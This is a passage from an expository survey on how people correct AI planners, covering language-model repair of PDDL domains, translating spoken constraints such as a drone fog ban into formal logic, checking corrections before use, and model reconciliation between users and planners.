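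Huang and colleagues used several instances of a language model instead of an expert. Each instance writes a version of every action, and a planner tries different combinations. Ten versions of each of five actions give 100,000 combinations, so another program first discards versions whose meaning seems too far from the original description. They estimate that the chance of getting at least one set of actions that yields a plan can rise from under 0.0001% with one instance to over 95% with several. However, such a set may still be wrong, for instance because it leaves out preconditions.

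Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher (2026), in *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models*, compared newer language models with the 2025 hitting-set method on 12 of its 15 randomly damaged domains. They left out one domain because its names are deliberately misleading. In some runs they gave the language model only the flawed domain, and in others they also gave it the test plans. The table gives averages over the domains. F1 combines precision and recall into one score, and the last column is the share of test plans that worked or failed as they should.

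| Repairer | Precision | Recall | F1 | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting-set method | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 100% |
| GLM 5.2, domain only | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, with test plans | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 92% |

The language models were much better at finding the original errors, but their repairs were not guaranteed to pass the tests. On a card-game domain called Thoughtful, the repairs from both models in the table passed only 6% of the tests. One missed error can make many plans fail, so a repair that is mostly right can still leave the planner unable to produce working plans.

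Giving the language models the test plans did not reliably help. With default settings, GLM 5.2's F1 score fell from 0.85 to 0.78 when it was given the plans. Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher suggest that long plans are hard to reason about together and may exceed the amount of text a model can process. They also warn that the benchmark domains are public, so the models may have memorized the correct versions during training. A company's private planning model of its depot would be a harder test.

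Language models have improved quickly at this task. Given only the domain and run with default settings, the best model released in 2025 had an F1 score of 0.53, compared with 0.85 for the best from 2026. The only closed model in the comparison was GPT-4o from 2024, so the strongest current models may do better. Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher recommend having a language model rank the plausible repairs and using a hitting-set method to ensure that the chosen ones pass every test, but they have not yet built such a system.

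### Keeping several repairs

A planner can act before committing to one repair. *Retaining Repair Hypotheses for Cost-Aware Execution* (Hwang and Won, 2026) describes a planner that keeps every repair that fits the observations so far and gives each a weight. This resembles making a plan robust across candidate models, but the planner can also use resources to run a test, and it drops any candidate that a result contradicts.

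The experiment used 24 simulated devices, each with two stages. A hidden rule, which acts as a precondition, determines which combinations of four on-off settings a stage accepts. The controller starts with a wrong rule for each stage and six observations. For each task, it can try one of four routes through the device or use a backup that always works and costs 8.

In one recorded task, the backup appeared to have the lowest expected cost. The controller could test, at a cost of 1, whether the second stage would accept a certain setting. Based on its candidates, the chance of acceptance was 27.8%. Acceptance would lower the expected cost of the best route from 8 to 3.41. The test's expected net saving was therefore 0.278 × (8 − 3.41) − 1, or about 0.28, so the controller ran it. The stage accepted the setting, and the total cost of the task was 4.25.

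Hwang and Won had GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, propose a repair for each of the 48 rules. It got 16 completely right. A controller that relied entirely on these repairs had a total cost of 9,227 over 1,536 separate tasks. Another controller gave half the weight to the AI's repair and spread the rest over all the repairs that fitted the observations. Its total cost was 9,030, or 2.14% less, without running any tests. The second controller did better on eight devices, worse on nine and the same on seven.

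Tests that cost only 0.25 each reduced the total to 8,323. When the total also included the cost of resetting the device and preparing it for each test, testing no longer saved money on separate tasks.

The results changed when the controllers did 64 tasks in a row on each device and learned from every attempt. Without tests, the controller that favoured the AI's repairs spent 8,500, while one that weighted all the fitting repairs equally spent 7,960. The first controller went straight to the backup 741 times and the second 571 times, so the second observed more of what the devices would accept. Its observations disproved 30 of the AI's 32 wrong repairs, compared with 16 for the first controller. The first controller gave too much weight to plausible repairs, so it didn't try the routes that would have shown they were wrong.

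These devices were simple enough for the controller to list every possible repair, which would rarely be practical for a full PDDL model. When there are only a few possible repairs, a planner could ask a person instead of running a test. One question about who attaches the labels might be enough to choose among the depot's three repairs.

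## Translating what people say into a form the planner can use

The operator who knows about the fog can describe the problem in one sentence, but the planner needs a formula built from facts such as `agentloc` and `have-photo`. The operator has to describe the problem correctly, and a person or program then has to translate that description into the right formula. A mistake in either step can give the planner a valid constraint with the wrong meaning.

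### Asking for a correction

Singh and colleagues showed each participant the drones' planned routes on a simple map, along with the expected paths of any moving targets. They also provided an intelligence update about something the planner's model could not represent, such as fog, strong headwinds or an enemy vessel with missiles. They then asked participants for a better plan, which they could make by changing the one on the map, and for a statement in ordinary language of the goals and preferences that would lead the planner to produce that plan.

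Asking people for both a statement and a plan makes it possible to compare the two. If the planner follows the statement and returns a plan very different from the person's own, it may have found a better plan, or the statement may have failed to express what the person wanted. In the task with the enemy vessel, the planner's plans had an average expected return of 70.7, compared with 73.8 for the participants' own plans. Singh and colleagues say the constraints did not control the drones as intended. They believe participants would have corrected the constraints if the study had shown them the new plans.

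People also leave out details that the formula needs. "Avoid the fog" does not specify which cells are foggy or for how long. It could forbid flying through fog or just taking photographs in it. It also leaves unclear whether a foggy photograph is better than none, which determines whether the constraint should be soft or hard. Asking the person a short follow-up question is usually better than having the translator guess.

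### Properties and commands

Singh and colleagues divide people's statements into two kinds. A declarative statement gives a property the plan should have, such as "photograph T1 outside the fog", where T1 is a target vessel. A control statement is a command, such as "send UAV1 to cell 4,3 and photograph T1". Participants used declarative statements more often than control statements.

| | "Photograph T1 outside the fog" | "Send UAV1 to cell 4,3 and photograph T1" |
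|---|---|---|
| The person chooses | The cells to avoid | The drone and the cell |
| The planner chooses | The drone, the cell, the route and the order of tasks | The route, the order of tasks and what the other drones do |
| If fog spreads to (4,3) | The request still works once someone updates the list of foggy cells | The request sends the drone into fog |

Leaving more to the planner helped in the fog task. Many participants' own plans sent UAV1 to (4,3) for the photograph, which left it three cells from an asset it had to visit. But most of their written statements only ruled out certain cells, so the planner could choose (4,1), one cell from the asset. Its plans had an average expected return of 80.9, slightly above the 79.7 for the participants' own plans. Singh and colleagues expect a larger advantage in complex missions, where nobody could write out a full plan by hand.

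A command is more useful when the operator needs to know exactly where a drone will be, perhaps because a helicopter is about to cross the area. A command can also work when the model has no terms for the reason. For example, an operator concerned about missiles can order a drone to stay in the south even if the model doesn't represent missiles.

Asking "why?" after a command can reveal the property the person cares about. If the operator chose (4,3) only because two other cells are foggy, the planner doesn't have to use (4,3).

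### A translation that lets the drone skip the visit

Singh and colleagues translated the participants' statements by hand. Writing temporal logic is difficult even for people who know it. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), the first study of researchers' and learners' misconceptions about linear temporal logic (LTL), tested both groups on reading and writing formulas.

One such error is in the drone study, which encoded "Move UAV1 to cell 4,3 and take picture of T1" with `sometime-after` and so did not require the visit. *LEXICON* (Mantenoglou, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) uses an English template for `sometime-after` that makes the condition explicit. For this instruction, it would read: if UAV1 is in cell 4,3 in some state, then UAV1 must have a photograph of T1 in that state or a later one. The paper's own example adds a separate `sometime` constraint to require the visit.

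Adding `(sometime (agentloc uav1 v4 v3))` fixes that error but leaves another. `have-photo` stays true after the drone takes the picture, so UAV1 could photograph T1 from the fog and then fly through (4,3). A stricter encoding requires the drone to take the picture in the cell:

```
(and (sometime (have-photo t1 uav1))
     (sometime-before
       (and (have-photo t1 uav1) (not (agentloc uav1 v4 v3)))
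       (and (have-photo t1 uav1) (agentloc uav1 v4 v3))))
```

The first part requires UAV1 to get the photograph. The second allows UAV1 to have the photograph outside cell (4,3) only if UAV1 has already had it inside that cell. UAV1 must therefore go to (4,3) and take the photograph there. As with the earlier fog constraint, this works only if UAV1 starts without the photograph and never loses it.

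| Plan | Original encoding | With a required visit | Photograph in the cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAV2 photographs T1, and UAV1 never enters (4,3) | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| UAV1 photographs T1 from the fog, then crosses (4,3) | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
| UAV1 crosses (4,3), then photographs T1 from the fog | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
| UAV1 photographs T1 from (4,3) | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

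Singh and colleagues encoded the statement as a preference, so in their system "forbidden" would mean "penalised".

The word "before" causes a similar problem. *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (Huang, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) gives language models an example in which "The agent must visit the bathroom before visiting the bedroom" becomes (¬bedroom) U bathroom. This formula requires a visit to the bathroom, whereas PDDL 3's `sometime-before` would also accept a plan that visits neither room. The English sentence can have either meaning, so the translator may have to ask the speaker.

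### From a sentence to a simulated plan

A language model can do the translation when no planning expert is available. Favier, La and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-powered Collaborative Task Planning Framework*, describe a system that lets people correct a planner without seeing any PDDL. It has six steps, shown here with the request "photograph T1 outside the fog":

1. **Decomposition.** A language model rewrites the request as smaller, more explicit statements that are closer to the planner's variables. Here, it might produce "UAV1 must not photograph T1 from (4,2)" and the same statement for (5,2). It briefly explains its choices, and the user can correct them in ordinary language.
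2. **Encoding.** A language model translates each statement into a hard PDDL 3 constraint.
3. **Syntax check.** A program checks that each constraint is valid PDDL 3 and returns automated feedback if it isn't.
4. **Translation back into English.** A second language model describes what each constraint means, and the user compares this with the original request. Using a different model makes it less likely that both will make the same mistake.
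5. **Planning.** The user chooses which constraints to activate and sets a time limit. The system builds these constraints into the planning problem and runs an ordinary planner.
6. **Simulation.** The user watches an animation of the plan and can then change the request and start again.

The syntax check would accept the faulty `sometime-after` constraint because it is valid PDDL 3. An accurate translation back into English would begin with "if", which might alert the user. The animation would show whether the drone had skipped the cell.

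A user can still miss an error in the English version. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people whether a set of formal rules would keep an agent safe and let it complete its task in a game of capture the flag. The participants' average accuracy was 45%, and MIT News reports that it was about the same when they saw the formulas in words. This result is a good reason to include the simulation, but it doesn't measure how well step 4 works, because predicting what rules will do is harder than comparing two sentences.

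The main limit Favier and colleagues report is that the problem description may lack the variables a constraint needs. Their system can encode the fog request only because someone can list the foggy cells and the model already records where each drone is. It could not encode "photograph T1 only when visibility is above two kilometres" if the model had no variable for visibility. They suggest that future versions could infer missing variables. They also note that hard constraints can make a problem slower to solve or unsolvable. Their paper is a demonstration and doesn't measure how often the translations are right.

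### Valid formulas with the wrong meaning

When the model lacks a variable that a request needs, the translator should report that it is missing. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, tested this with 90 goals for planning problems, many of them based on video games. Employees of their company wrote the goals, and more than half came from people who had never written PDDL and couldn't see the planning models. Half the goals couldn't be expressed in the model provided.

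Six language models from 2025 responded correctly to 92% to 96% of the goals. In total, they made 18 errors by translating goals that the planning model could not express, and nine by rejecting goals that it could. The first kind of error is more dangerous because the planner will plan for whatever goal it is given. An earlier prompt produced many more of these errors. Balyo and colleagues reduced them by listing in the prompt reasons why a goal might be impossible to express, such as a missing predicate. They did not check whether the models' explanations for rejecting goals were right.

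Only one of the 540 responses contained invalid syntax, so a syntax check would have caught almost none of the errors. In other tests, too, translations had valid syntax more often than the right meaning. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) cites results on Planetarium, a benchmark for translation into PDDL, where more than 96% of translations had valid syntax but only 24.8% to 34.2% had the right meaning. *LTLGuard* (2026) used a small language model with software that enforced the grammar and supplied relevant examples. The output was valid LTL 92.8% of the time and correct LTL 67.1% of the time.

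Sometimes the translation leaves out part of the request. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) tested the translation of a rule that only the person who started a call could talk and that everyone else could only listen. The resulting formulas often covered the talker or the listeners but not both. A user checking such a formula has to look for missing parts as well as check that the rest is right.

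*End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) found that language models made more errors when the correct formula was larger, had more layers of temporal operators or required a larger finite-state machine. The length of the English request had a less consistent effect. Splitting a request into simpler statements, as Favier and colleagues do, should therefore help. Letting the user settle ambiguities may help even more. The survey cites a test of LTL translation in which doing so raised accuracy from 44.4% to 86.1%.

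When conditions change, updating only the affected part of a translation is safer than rewriting all of it. In *Robust Asynchronous Planning via Auto-Formalization* (2026), language models wrote scheduling problems for a constraint solver, then received news of events during the task. The success rate was 46.1% when the models rewrote the whole problem and 84.5% when they updated only the affected constraints.

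### Searching for a better translation

If the first translation may be wrong, a program can try variations of it. Burns, Hughes and Sycara (2024), in *Aligning LLM+PDDL Symbolic Plans with Human Objective Specifications through Evolutionary Algorithm Guidance*, used GPT-4, an OpenAI model, to produce the first translation. GPT-4 restated each request in terms of objects in the planning problem, then translated that version into PDDL 3. For example, it restated "Don't remove any underwater debris" as a list of each piece of debris and the place where it had to stay.

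Their program made 20 variations by adding, removing, or negating constraints, or by changing their operators or objects. A planner produced a plan for each variation, and a small neural network judged whether the plan followed the original English request. The program kept the best half and replaced the rest with new combinations and variations. It stopped after three rounds, or sooner if a plan received a perfect score.

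The main test simulated the aftermath of a disaster at sea, where vessels had to clear debris and move a damaged ship. Burns and colleagues wrote several basic requests and had a language model rephrase them, which gave 277 requests in total. They also wrote the correct constraints for each basic request, and a separate program checked the plans against those constraints.

| | The search gave a valid plan | The search gave an invalid plan |
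|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4's translation gave a valid plan** | 56 | 34 |
| **GPT-4's translation did not** | 76 | 111 |

The search raised the share of valid plans from 32.5% to 47.7%. It fixed 76 of GPT-4's 187 failures but turned 34 of its 90 successes into failures. In a second test, on satellites, the share rose from 6.4% to 33.6%.

The results varied greatly between requests. For one request about a scout vessel reaching a place before another vessel moved, the number of valid plans rose from 16 out of 30 to all 30. For "All assets are at the ship dock at the end of the plan", it fell from 28 to three. That request needed several extra actions, and the search often failed to find suitable constraints within three rounds.

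The neural network was another weak point, with only 75% accuracy on its validation data. If the system had always been able to tell which of the two plans was valid, it would have succeeded on 166 of the 277 requests, or 60%. The network also scored plans only on whether they followed the request, so it did not penalize plans that were longer because of an unnecessary constraint.

### Natural language, menus and manual control

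An accurate translator is useful only if people find it easier than the alternatives. Ye, Luebbers and Gombolay, in *A Natural Language Interface for Multi-Constraint Spatiotemporal Planning*, compared three ways to plan a ship's route in the Gulf of Mexico. Their study, from Georgia Tech, had 30 participants, who each used all three in random order:

- With manual control, they clicked on the map to move the ship.
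- With templates, they chose requirements from menus, and a scheduler and route planner found the route.
- With natural language, they typed a request. GPT-4 wrote code to set up the same scheduler and route planner, and a second component explained the code in English.

The researchers showed participants videos of the routes instead of written instructions so that they would not copy the wording. Participants had to work out the rule behind each route and reproduce it on three maps, with up to five attempts per map.

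| Average result | Manual | Templates | Natural language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning time compared with templates | 49% less | – | 27% less |
| Travel time compared with the target route | 1.62 times | 1.01 times | 1.01 times |
| Attempts before accepting a plan | 2.67 | 3.13 | 1.90 |
| Usability score (higher is better) | 73.5 | 69.4 | 84.0 |
| Workload score (lower is better) | 30.1 | 26.4 | 15.8 |

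Natural language was faster than the menus and led to equally good routes. Manual control took the least planning time, but the routes were much slower. Natural language's advantage over the menus partly reflects the choice of tasks, because two of the five types involved rules that the menus could not directly express, such as visiting every city east of the starting point. Ye and colleagues included these to test how well natural language handled new requirements. The advantage might be smaller for a job that the menus fully cover.

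The language model produced incorrect plans in about 5% of attempts. A common cause was reading "go to Fish A, B, C" as an instruction to visit any one of the three fishing sites. The scheduler takes a list of places and the minimum number to visit, so this mistake can come down to entering a minimum of 1 instead of 3. Some participants preferred the menus because they could see all the settings. Ye and colleagues suggest combining the two by having the language model fill in a form that the user can inspect.

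### Benchmarks for constraints in ordinary language

Huang, Mohan and colleagues created CoPE, a benchmark that adds one-sentence constraints to planning problems. It has 100 hand-written constraints for each of two domains, stacking blocks and finding a coin in a house. Some constraints apply to states, such as "no stack may ever be more than one block high", and others apply to actions, such as "if you move the red block, move the yellow block immediately afterwards". PDDL 3's constraints cannot directly express rules about actions, so the language model may have to change the action descriptions or add a predicate.

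In CoPE, language models either write a plan themselves or write a planning model for a separate planner to solve. The table gives the percentage of block-stacking problems that Gemini 3 Flash, the strongest model in the updated results, solved.

| What the language model writes | Without the constraint | With the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| The plan | 98 | 59 |
| A PDDL model that includes the constraint from the start | 97 | 60 |
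| A PDDL model, then an edit for the constraint | 97 | 74 |
| The same, with up to three attempts to fix reported errors | 97 | 76 |
| A PDDL 3 model and edit, with the same number of attempts | 100 | 74 |

Gemini could describe the basic problem almost perfectly, so most of its failures came from the constraint. Adding the constraint in a separate step helped Gemini, but not every language model or method. An operator correcting an existing planner would already have a working model, so the editing results are the most relevant.

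The translation also depended on meaningful names. When Huang, Mohan and colleagues replaced the names in the block-stacking problems with terms such as "action3" and "object1", Gemini still wrote working PDDL models for all the problems that had no constraints, but it succeeded on only 31% of those that did.

LexiCon, a benchmark by Mantenoglou, Hazra and colleagues, tests how well a language model can plan without a separate planner when given several constraints in English. Its software adds constraints that rule out the original best plan but leave the problem solvable, then translates them into English using fixed templates. The problems cover five domains and have up to ten constraints each.

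OpenAI's o3 found an optimal plan for 76% of block-stacking problems with one constraint, 30% with three, 26% with five, 10% with seven and none with ten. Its plans were often invalid as well as too long. Language models sometimes misread a constraint, but they also lost track of where things were or tried actions whose preconditions did not hold. GPT-5, from 2025, is the newest model in the published results, and it also did worse with more constraints. These scores probably underestimate today's models, which are much stronger. A conventional planner found the optimal plan for every problem in the benchmark, but it received the constraints as formulas, so it did not have to translate them.

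## Checking a correction before the system acts on it

Suppose an operator reports fog over cells (4,2) and (5,2), a translator turns the report into a constraint, and the planner returns a new route. The correction can still fail in four ways, and each needs its own check.

| Question | How the fog correction could fail | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Is the person right about the world? | The fog is over (4,1), not (4,2). | A second source, such as a camera or another observer |
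| Does the encoding say what the person meant? | It bars the drone from flying through fog, not just from taking photographs there. | Test plans that it must accept or reject |
| Is the new plan good? | The drone avoids the fog but flies twelve cells out of its way. | Simulation, and a comparison with the old plan |
| How long and where should the correction apply? | The ban stays in force after the fog has lifted. | An expiry time and a list of the cells and tasks it covers |

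Passing one check says nothing about the others. A perfectly encoded constraint about fog that isn't there will pass every test plan.

### A second source

*Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai et al., 2026) describes a wheelchair-mounted robot arm that its user can overrule. When the user asks why the arm can't do something, a language model searches the robot's records of objects and actions for a mismatch with the user's understanding and explains it. For example, the records may list the microwave as closed. If the user replies "But the microwave is open!", the system overwrites the record without looking at the microwave.

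The system checks more carefully when the user reports a missing object. If the user insists that there is a mug on the table, a vision model looks for it in the camera image and may suggest moving the wheelchair for a better view. If the model still can't find the mug, the system adds it anyway and asks the user to steer the arm towards it to record its position. The camera check can therefore confirm the user's claim but never block it. Accepting an unconfirmed claim is reasonable for a mug in plain view, but riskier for a door that the arm is about to reach through.

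Besch and colleagues ran 40 test episodes three times each. The system explained missing objects correctly every time and unmet preconditions 79% of the time. The errors seemed to come mainly from odd names in the robot's records, such as `ikea_bagganas` for a kitchen cabinet, and adding a dictionary of these names raised the 79% to 92%. The tests graded the robot's explanations and its suggestions for moving, so they don't measure how often a user's correction would be true.

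A second source also has to be independent of the first. Two operators who have read the same weather bulletin count as one.

### Test plans and comparisons

To check the encoding, the person can describe a few short plans that the correction should allow and a few that it should forbid. A plan in which UAV1 never enters cell (4,3) would have exposed the faulty `sometime-after` constraint, which accepts it even though the operator wanted UAV1 to go there. The reader has to spot such a mistake in a translation back into English, but a test plan reveals it when the constraint accepts a plan it should reject, or the reverse.

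The best test plans lie just inside and just outside the correction's intended scope, such as a plan that crosses the fog with a photograph already taken. It helps if the person writes them before seeing the formula, while they still remember what they meant. A repaired action model needs new test plans, because it will usually pass the ones used to make the repair.

Simulation can show whether the new plan is good only if the simulator includes what the planner's model lacks. If the model omits fog, for example, a simulator built from it will show a perfect photograph even when the camera is in fog. An animation of the route can still help, because an operator who knows where the fog is can see whether the route enters it.

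Comparing the old plan with the new one gives a different kind of evidence. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) uses a similar comparison to answer users' "why not?" questions, turning each question into an extra constraint on the planning problem. Since a constraint only removes plans, the best remaining plan can't score higher in the planner's own model than the previous best. If the person is wrong, the drop in score measures how much worse the corrected plan is.

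In the fog task, photographing from the fog loses 10 points on average, and each extra action loses 1. If the report is right with probability p and the detour takes k extra actions, following the report gains 10p − k points on average. A one-action detour is worth taking if the report has more than a 10% chance of being right, so the drone can act on an unconfirmed report. An eight-action detour requires more than an 80% chance, so it is worth some effort to find a second source first.

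A repair to the action model can also lower the cost of the best plan, since it may add effects or remove preconditions. A sudden drop in cost may mean that the repair has added a real option that the model lacked, such as a ferry, or that it has allowed a step that wouldn't work in reality, like the repair that let the depot post unlabelled parcels. In either case, someone should check the step that the repair made possible.

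### When a correct fix outlives its reason

Suppose the fog report is right and the ban sends the drone on a three-action detour. The ban gains 7 points on that photograph. The fog then lifts, but nobody removes the ban, and it loses 3 points on every later photograph of the same kind. After three of them, the ban has lost more points than it gained.

The ban does more harm if the fog drifts onto the cell where the detour ends. The drone then takes three extra actions to get a poor photograph, and scores 13 points less than it would have from (4,2), the banned cell. If a vessel later appears that is visible only from (4,2), a hard ban prevents the drone from photographing it at all.

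This does not look like a failure, because the drone completes its detours as planned. It no longer takes photographs from the banned cells, so it collects no evidence that they have become usable again.

An expiry time limits the damage, and the formula above can help set it, with p now standing for the chance that the fog is still there. Suppose that chance halves every hour. A ban that adds three actions to the plan is then worth keeping for about an hour and three-quarters, until p falls to 0.3, and a ban that adds one action is worth keeping for about three hours and twenty minutes.

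Some corrections shouldn't expire automatically. Lifting an airspace closure too early could put a drone in front of an aircraft, whereas the risk with a fog ban is a spoiled photograph. When the closure's expiry time arrives, the system should prompt someone to ask the airport and keep the closure in place until the airport answers. A new ferry service needs no expiry time and belongs in the domain model. The system should store the reason for every correction with its constraint, because someone who finds an unexplained ban on two map cells six months later can't tell whether it still matters.

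### Finding the disagreement behind a disputed plan

People often object to a plan without knowing which part of the model produced it. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) proposed model reconciliation, which finds that part by comparing the planner's model with the user's and looking for the fewest differences that account for the disputed plan.

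Their example is Fetch, a mobile robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives, or it may topple over. To move a block, the robot plans to pick it up, tuck, move and put it down. To a user who doesn't know about toppling, `tuck` looks like a wasted step. The two models differ in three places:

- In the robot's model, `move` requires a tucked arm.
- In the robot's model, `move` also requires a lowered torso.
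- In the robot's model, `tuck` lowers the torso as well as tucking the arm.

The method starts from the user's model and changes it one difference at a time towards the robot's. After each change, a planner checks whether the disputed plan π is now the cheapest. The search wants the smallest set of changes that produces a model M in which

C(π, M) = C*(M)

where C(π, M) is the cost of the disputed plan in M and C*(M) is the cost of the best plan. Here the first difference is enough. Once the user knows that `move` requires a tucked arm, the robot's plan is the shortest one that works.

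Such an explanation can become invalid when the user learns more. If the user then learns that `move` also needs a lowered torso, but still thinks that `tuck` leaves the torso up, they will expect the plan to fail. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore define a stricter kind of explanation, called monotonic, which stays valid whatever else the user learns about the robot's model. For Fetch, adding that `tuck` lowers the torso would be enough.

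All these changes move the user's model towards the planner's. This is appropriate for Fetch because the robot really does topple, but in the fog example the planner's model is the one that is wrong. The operator's model requires clear air for a photograph and the planner's doesn't, so the method's explanation for the foggy route would be that photographs don't need clear air. This false explanation is still useful because it shows the operator exactly which requirement the planner lacks. Chakraborti and colleagues allow the user to "negotiate" at this point instead of accepting the explanation, for instance to get the robot's model changed.

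The later procedure in *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) does not allow for the possibility that the user knows something the system's model lacks. The user proposes a plan, the system refutes it, and the user updates their model and tries again until their model has no plans left. If the user knew about a ferry that was missing from the system's model, the system would still refute a plan that used the ferry.

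The method also needs a copy of the user's model, which Chakraborti and colleagues assumed they had in PDDL. *Approximating Human Models During Argumentation-based Dialogues* (2024) points out that this assumption can lead to poor explanations. Several sets of differences may also be equally small, and according to *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), users value them differently even when they are equivalent in theory.

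### Who should win

RADAR, a planning aid for fire chiefs, lets the user accept or reject each difference between its model and theirs. In an example from *RADAR* (Grover, Sengupta and colleagues, 2020), a commander is planning the response to a fire in Tempe, Arizona. The commander asks why RADAR's plan includes unexpected steps to alert the fire chief at two stations. RADAR lists two preconditions that the commander's model lacks: someone must alert the chief before deploying rescuers, and also before deploying big engines. The commander accepts the first but rejects the second, so RADAR removes the second from its own model and makes a new plan.

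One reason for the veto is that the planner's model can go wrong after the user has approved it. This can happen when a system automatically collects information from outside sources, as Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) note in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*.

But the commander may be wrong, in which case removing the precondition could send out engines without the station chief's knowledge. The rule might be outdated, or someone might have added it after an accident. RADAR can't determine which, and the commander's authority over the operation isn't evidence either way.

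The decision should depend on who has seen the relevant fact most recently and directly, and on what happens if they are mistaken, rather than favor either side by default. It is sensible to apply a new restriction at once but to get confirmation before removing an old one. In this case, confirmation takes one call to the chief, who can say whether the rule still applies. The case for applying a restriction at once is weaker when the restriction would itself delay a rescue, and someone then has to decide quickly.

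*Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (Moorman, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption that either the person or the robot starts with the correct model. A language model judges from the conversation which of them is missing a fact, and the system gives that fact to whichever one lacks it. In the proposed experiment, however, the person's and the robot's information is accurate but incomplete, so combining it is enough. Combining information can't resolve the contradiction between the commander and RADAR.

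There is also no good evidence on how well people use a veto. Grover and colleagues found fire chiefs hard to recruit, so they tested a related system on students planning their degree courses. The system's error checks and suggested actions saved time and made the students more satisfied, but the experiment didn't vary the veto.

### Wishes that cannot be met together

A correction can be true, well encoded and up to date, and still conflict with something else the person wants. Plan-space explanations address this by describing all the possible plans instead of justifying one.

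A minimal conflict is a set of wishes that no plan can satisfy together, but some plan could satisfy the rest if any one were dropped. A minimal correction is a set of wishes whose removal makes the rest achievable, with nothing removed unnecessarily. Suppose a parent wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a match, but dinner and the match overlap. The only minimal conflict is {dinner, match}, and the parent can correct it by dropping either one. The corrections are hitting sets for the conflicts, like Lin and colleagues' model repairs.

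*RADAR-X* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2020) uses the same idea when a user proposes part of a plan. In its example, a fire chief wants to post on social media and also address the press, and to send both small and big engines. The model allows only one action from each pair. RADAR-X first explains why the proposal fails, then offers help in one of three forms: the nearest plan that works, the conflicting pairs, or all the largest possible combinations. The nearest plan is quickest for the chief, but the other two forms reveal more about the chief's preferences because they require a choice.

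*Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations* (Eifler and Hoffmann, 2020) describes an early test of a web tool that let users pick wishes for a delivery problem, see a plan, and ask why it didn't satisfy some other wish. A typical answer was that if the red truck avoided a certain road, packages 0 and 2 couldn't travel in the same truck. Six planning researchers from Eifler and Hoffmann's own group tried it, each with up to ten attempts to score as many points as possible out of 14. The three who could ask questions all reached 9, in 6.3 attempts on average. Of the three who couldn't, one gave up after five attempts and the other two averaged 8.5 after using all ten. Six participants are too few to establish much, but the test did show that the tool couldn't help at the start, when almost all of them chose wishes that no plan could satisfy together, because it could answer questions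 only about an existing plan.

In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger experiment in which people could also ask about impossible selections. They recruited 131 members of the public and gave them 15 minutes to plan a family's day. The 19 activities were worth 37 points in total, but because of 224 minimal conflicts among them, the best possible plan scored 27. That plan left out six activities, including a drink with friends worth 3 points, the most any activity was worth.

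One group chose questions from a fixed list and got answers from templates. The other group could type questions freely or click on suggested ones, and language models translated the questions and answers. The same program computed the conflicts for both groups.

| Result | Templates (65 people) | Language-model dialogue (66 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, out of 27 | 20.5 | 20.8 |
| People who found the best plan | 9 | 10 |
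| Average time in minutes | 14.0 | 13.9 |
| Average number of questions | 22.8 | 11.4 |

The dialogue therefore made no measurable difference to the plans. However, people who used it rated the explanations as significantly more helpful and asked half as many questions, partly because one typed question could trigger several queries to the program. Within the dialogue group, those who asked more questions tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.33), but this may be because more motivated participants both asked more questions and scored higher.

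The experiment compared two ways of explaining conflicts but had no group without explanations. Fouilhé and colleagues cite an earlier study that found such explanations better than none. They also turned off the part of the system that translates new wishes, so that everyone would solve the same problem. In a manual check of 100 questions, the language model interpreted 91 correctly, but nobody measured the accuracy of its conflict summaries. Accuracy matters more for a correction than for a family outing, because a fluent summary that omits one conflict could lead an operator to give up the wrong thing.

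### When no valid plan is left

When the planner reports that no plan satisfies the correction, the system should make clear whether the planner has proved this or just run out of time. Rerunning the test plans is also worthwhile, because a common cause of this result is an encoding that forbids too much.

If the correction is right but leaves no workable plan, the operator can loosen the correction or try to change the situation. For example, if fog covers every useful cell, the operator can turn the hard ban into a soft one. When a goal is out of reach, RADAR looks for the fewest changes to the starting state that would make it possible, such as one more available ambulance, which a commander may be able to arrange.

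When several constraints conflict, a list of every correction is little use in an emergency. The family's day had 313 corrections. Computing the list also takes so long that Fouilhé and colleagues did it before the experiment began. Ranking the constraints in advance is faster. The planner then adds them one at a time, starting with the most important, and skips any that would leave no plan, so ten constraints need at most ten runs of the planner.

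A strict ranking is safer than penalties for this purpose. If entering closed airspace carries a penalty of 50 and each foggy photograph carries a penalty of 10, a planner that minimises the total will enter the airspace to avoid six foggy photographs. A strict ranking that puts the airspace rule above photograph quality prevents this trade, however many photographs are foggy.

The last resort is a safe action that needs no new plan, such as flying a drone back to base. Designers have to choose this action beforehand, but the system still has to check it against the correction, because the direct route home may cross the runway approach that the operator has just reported closed. Hovering until someone decides what to do is safe only while the battery lasts.

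## Correcting planners built on language models

A language model can do the planning itself instead of translating for a separate planner or repairing its PDDL. In a language-model agent, software gives the model a request, instructions and tools, such as a booking service or a code editor, and the model writes a plan or chooses one action at a time. Nobody has written down the preconditions and effects of these actions, so a person who spots a mistake can't correct it by adding a line to an action such as `drive` or defining a predicate.

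### General knowledge and local facts

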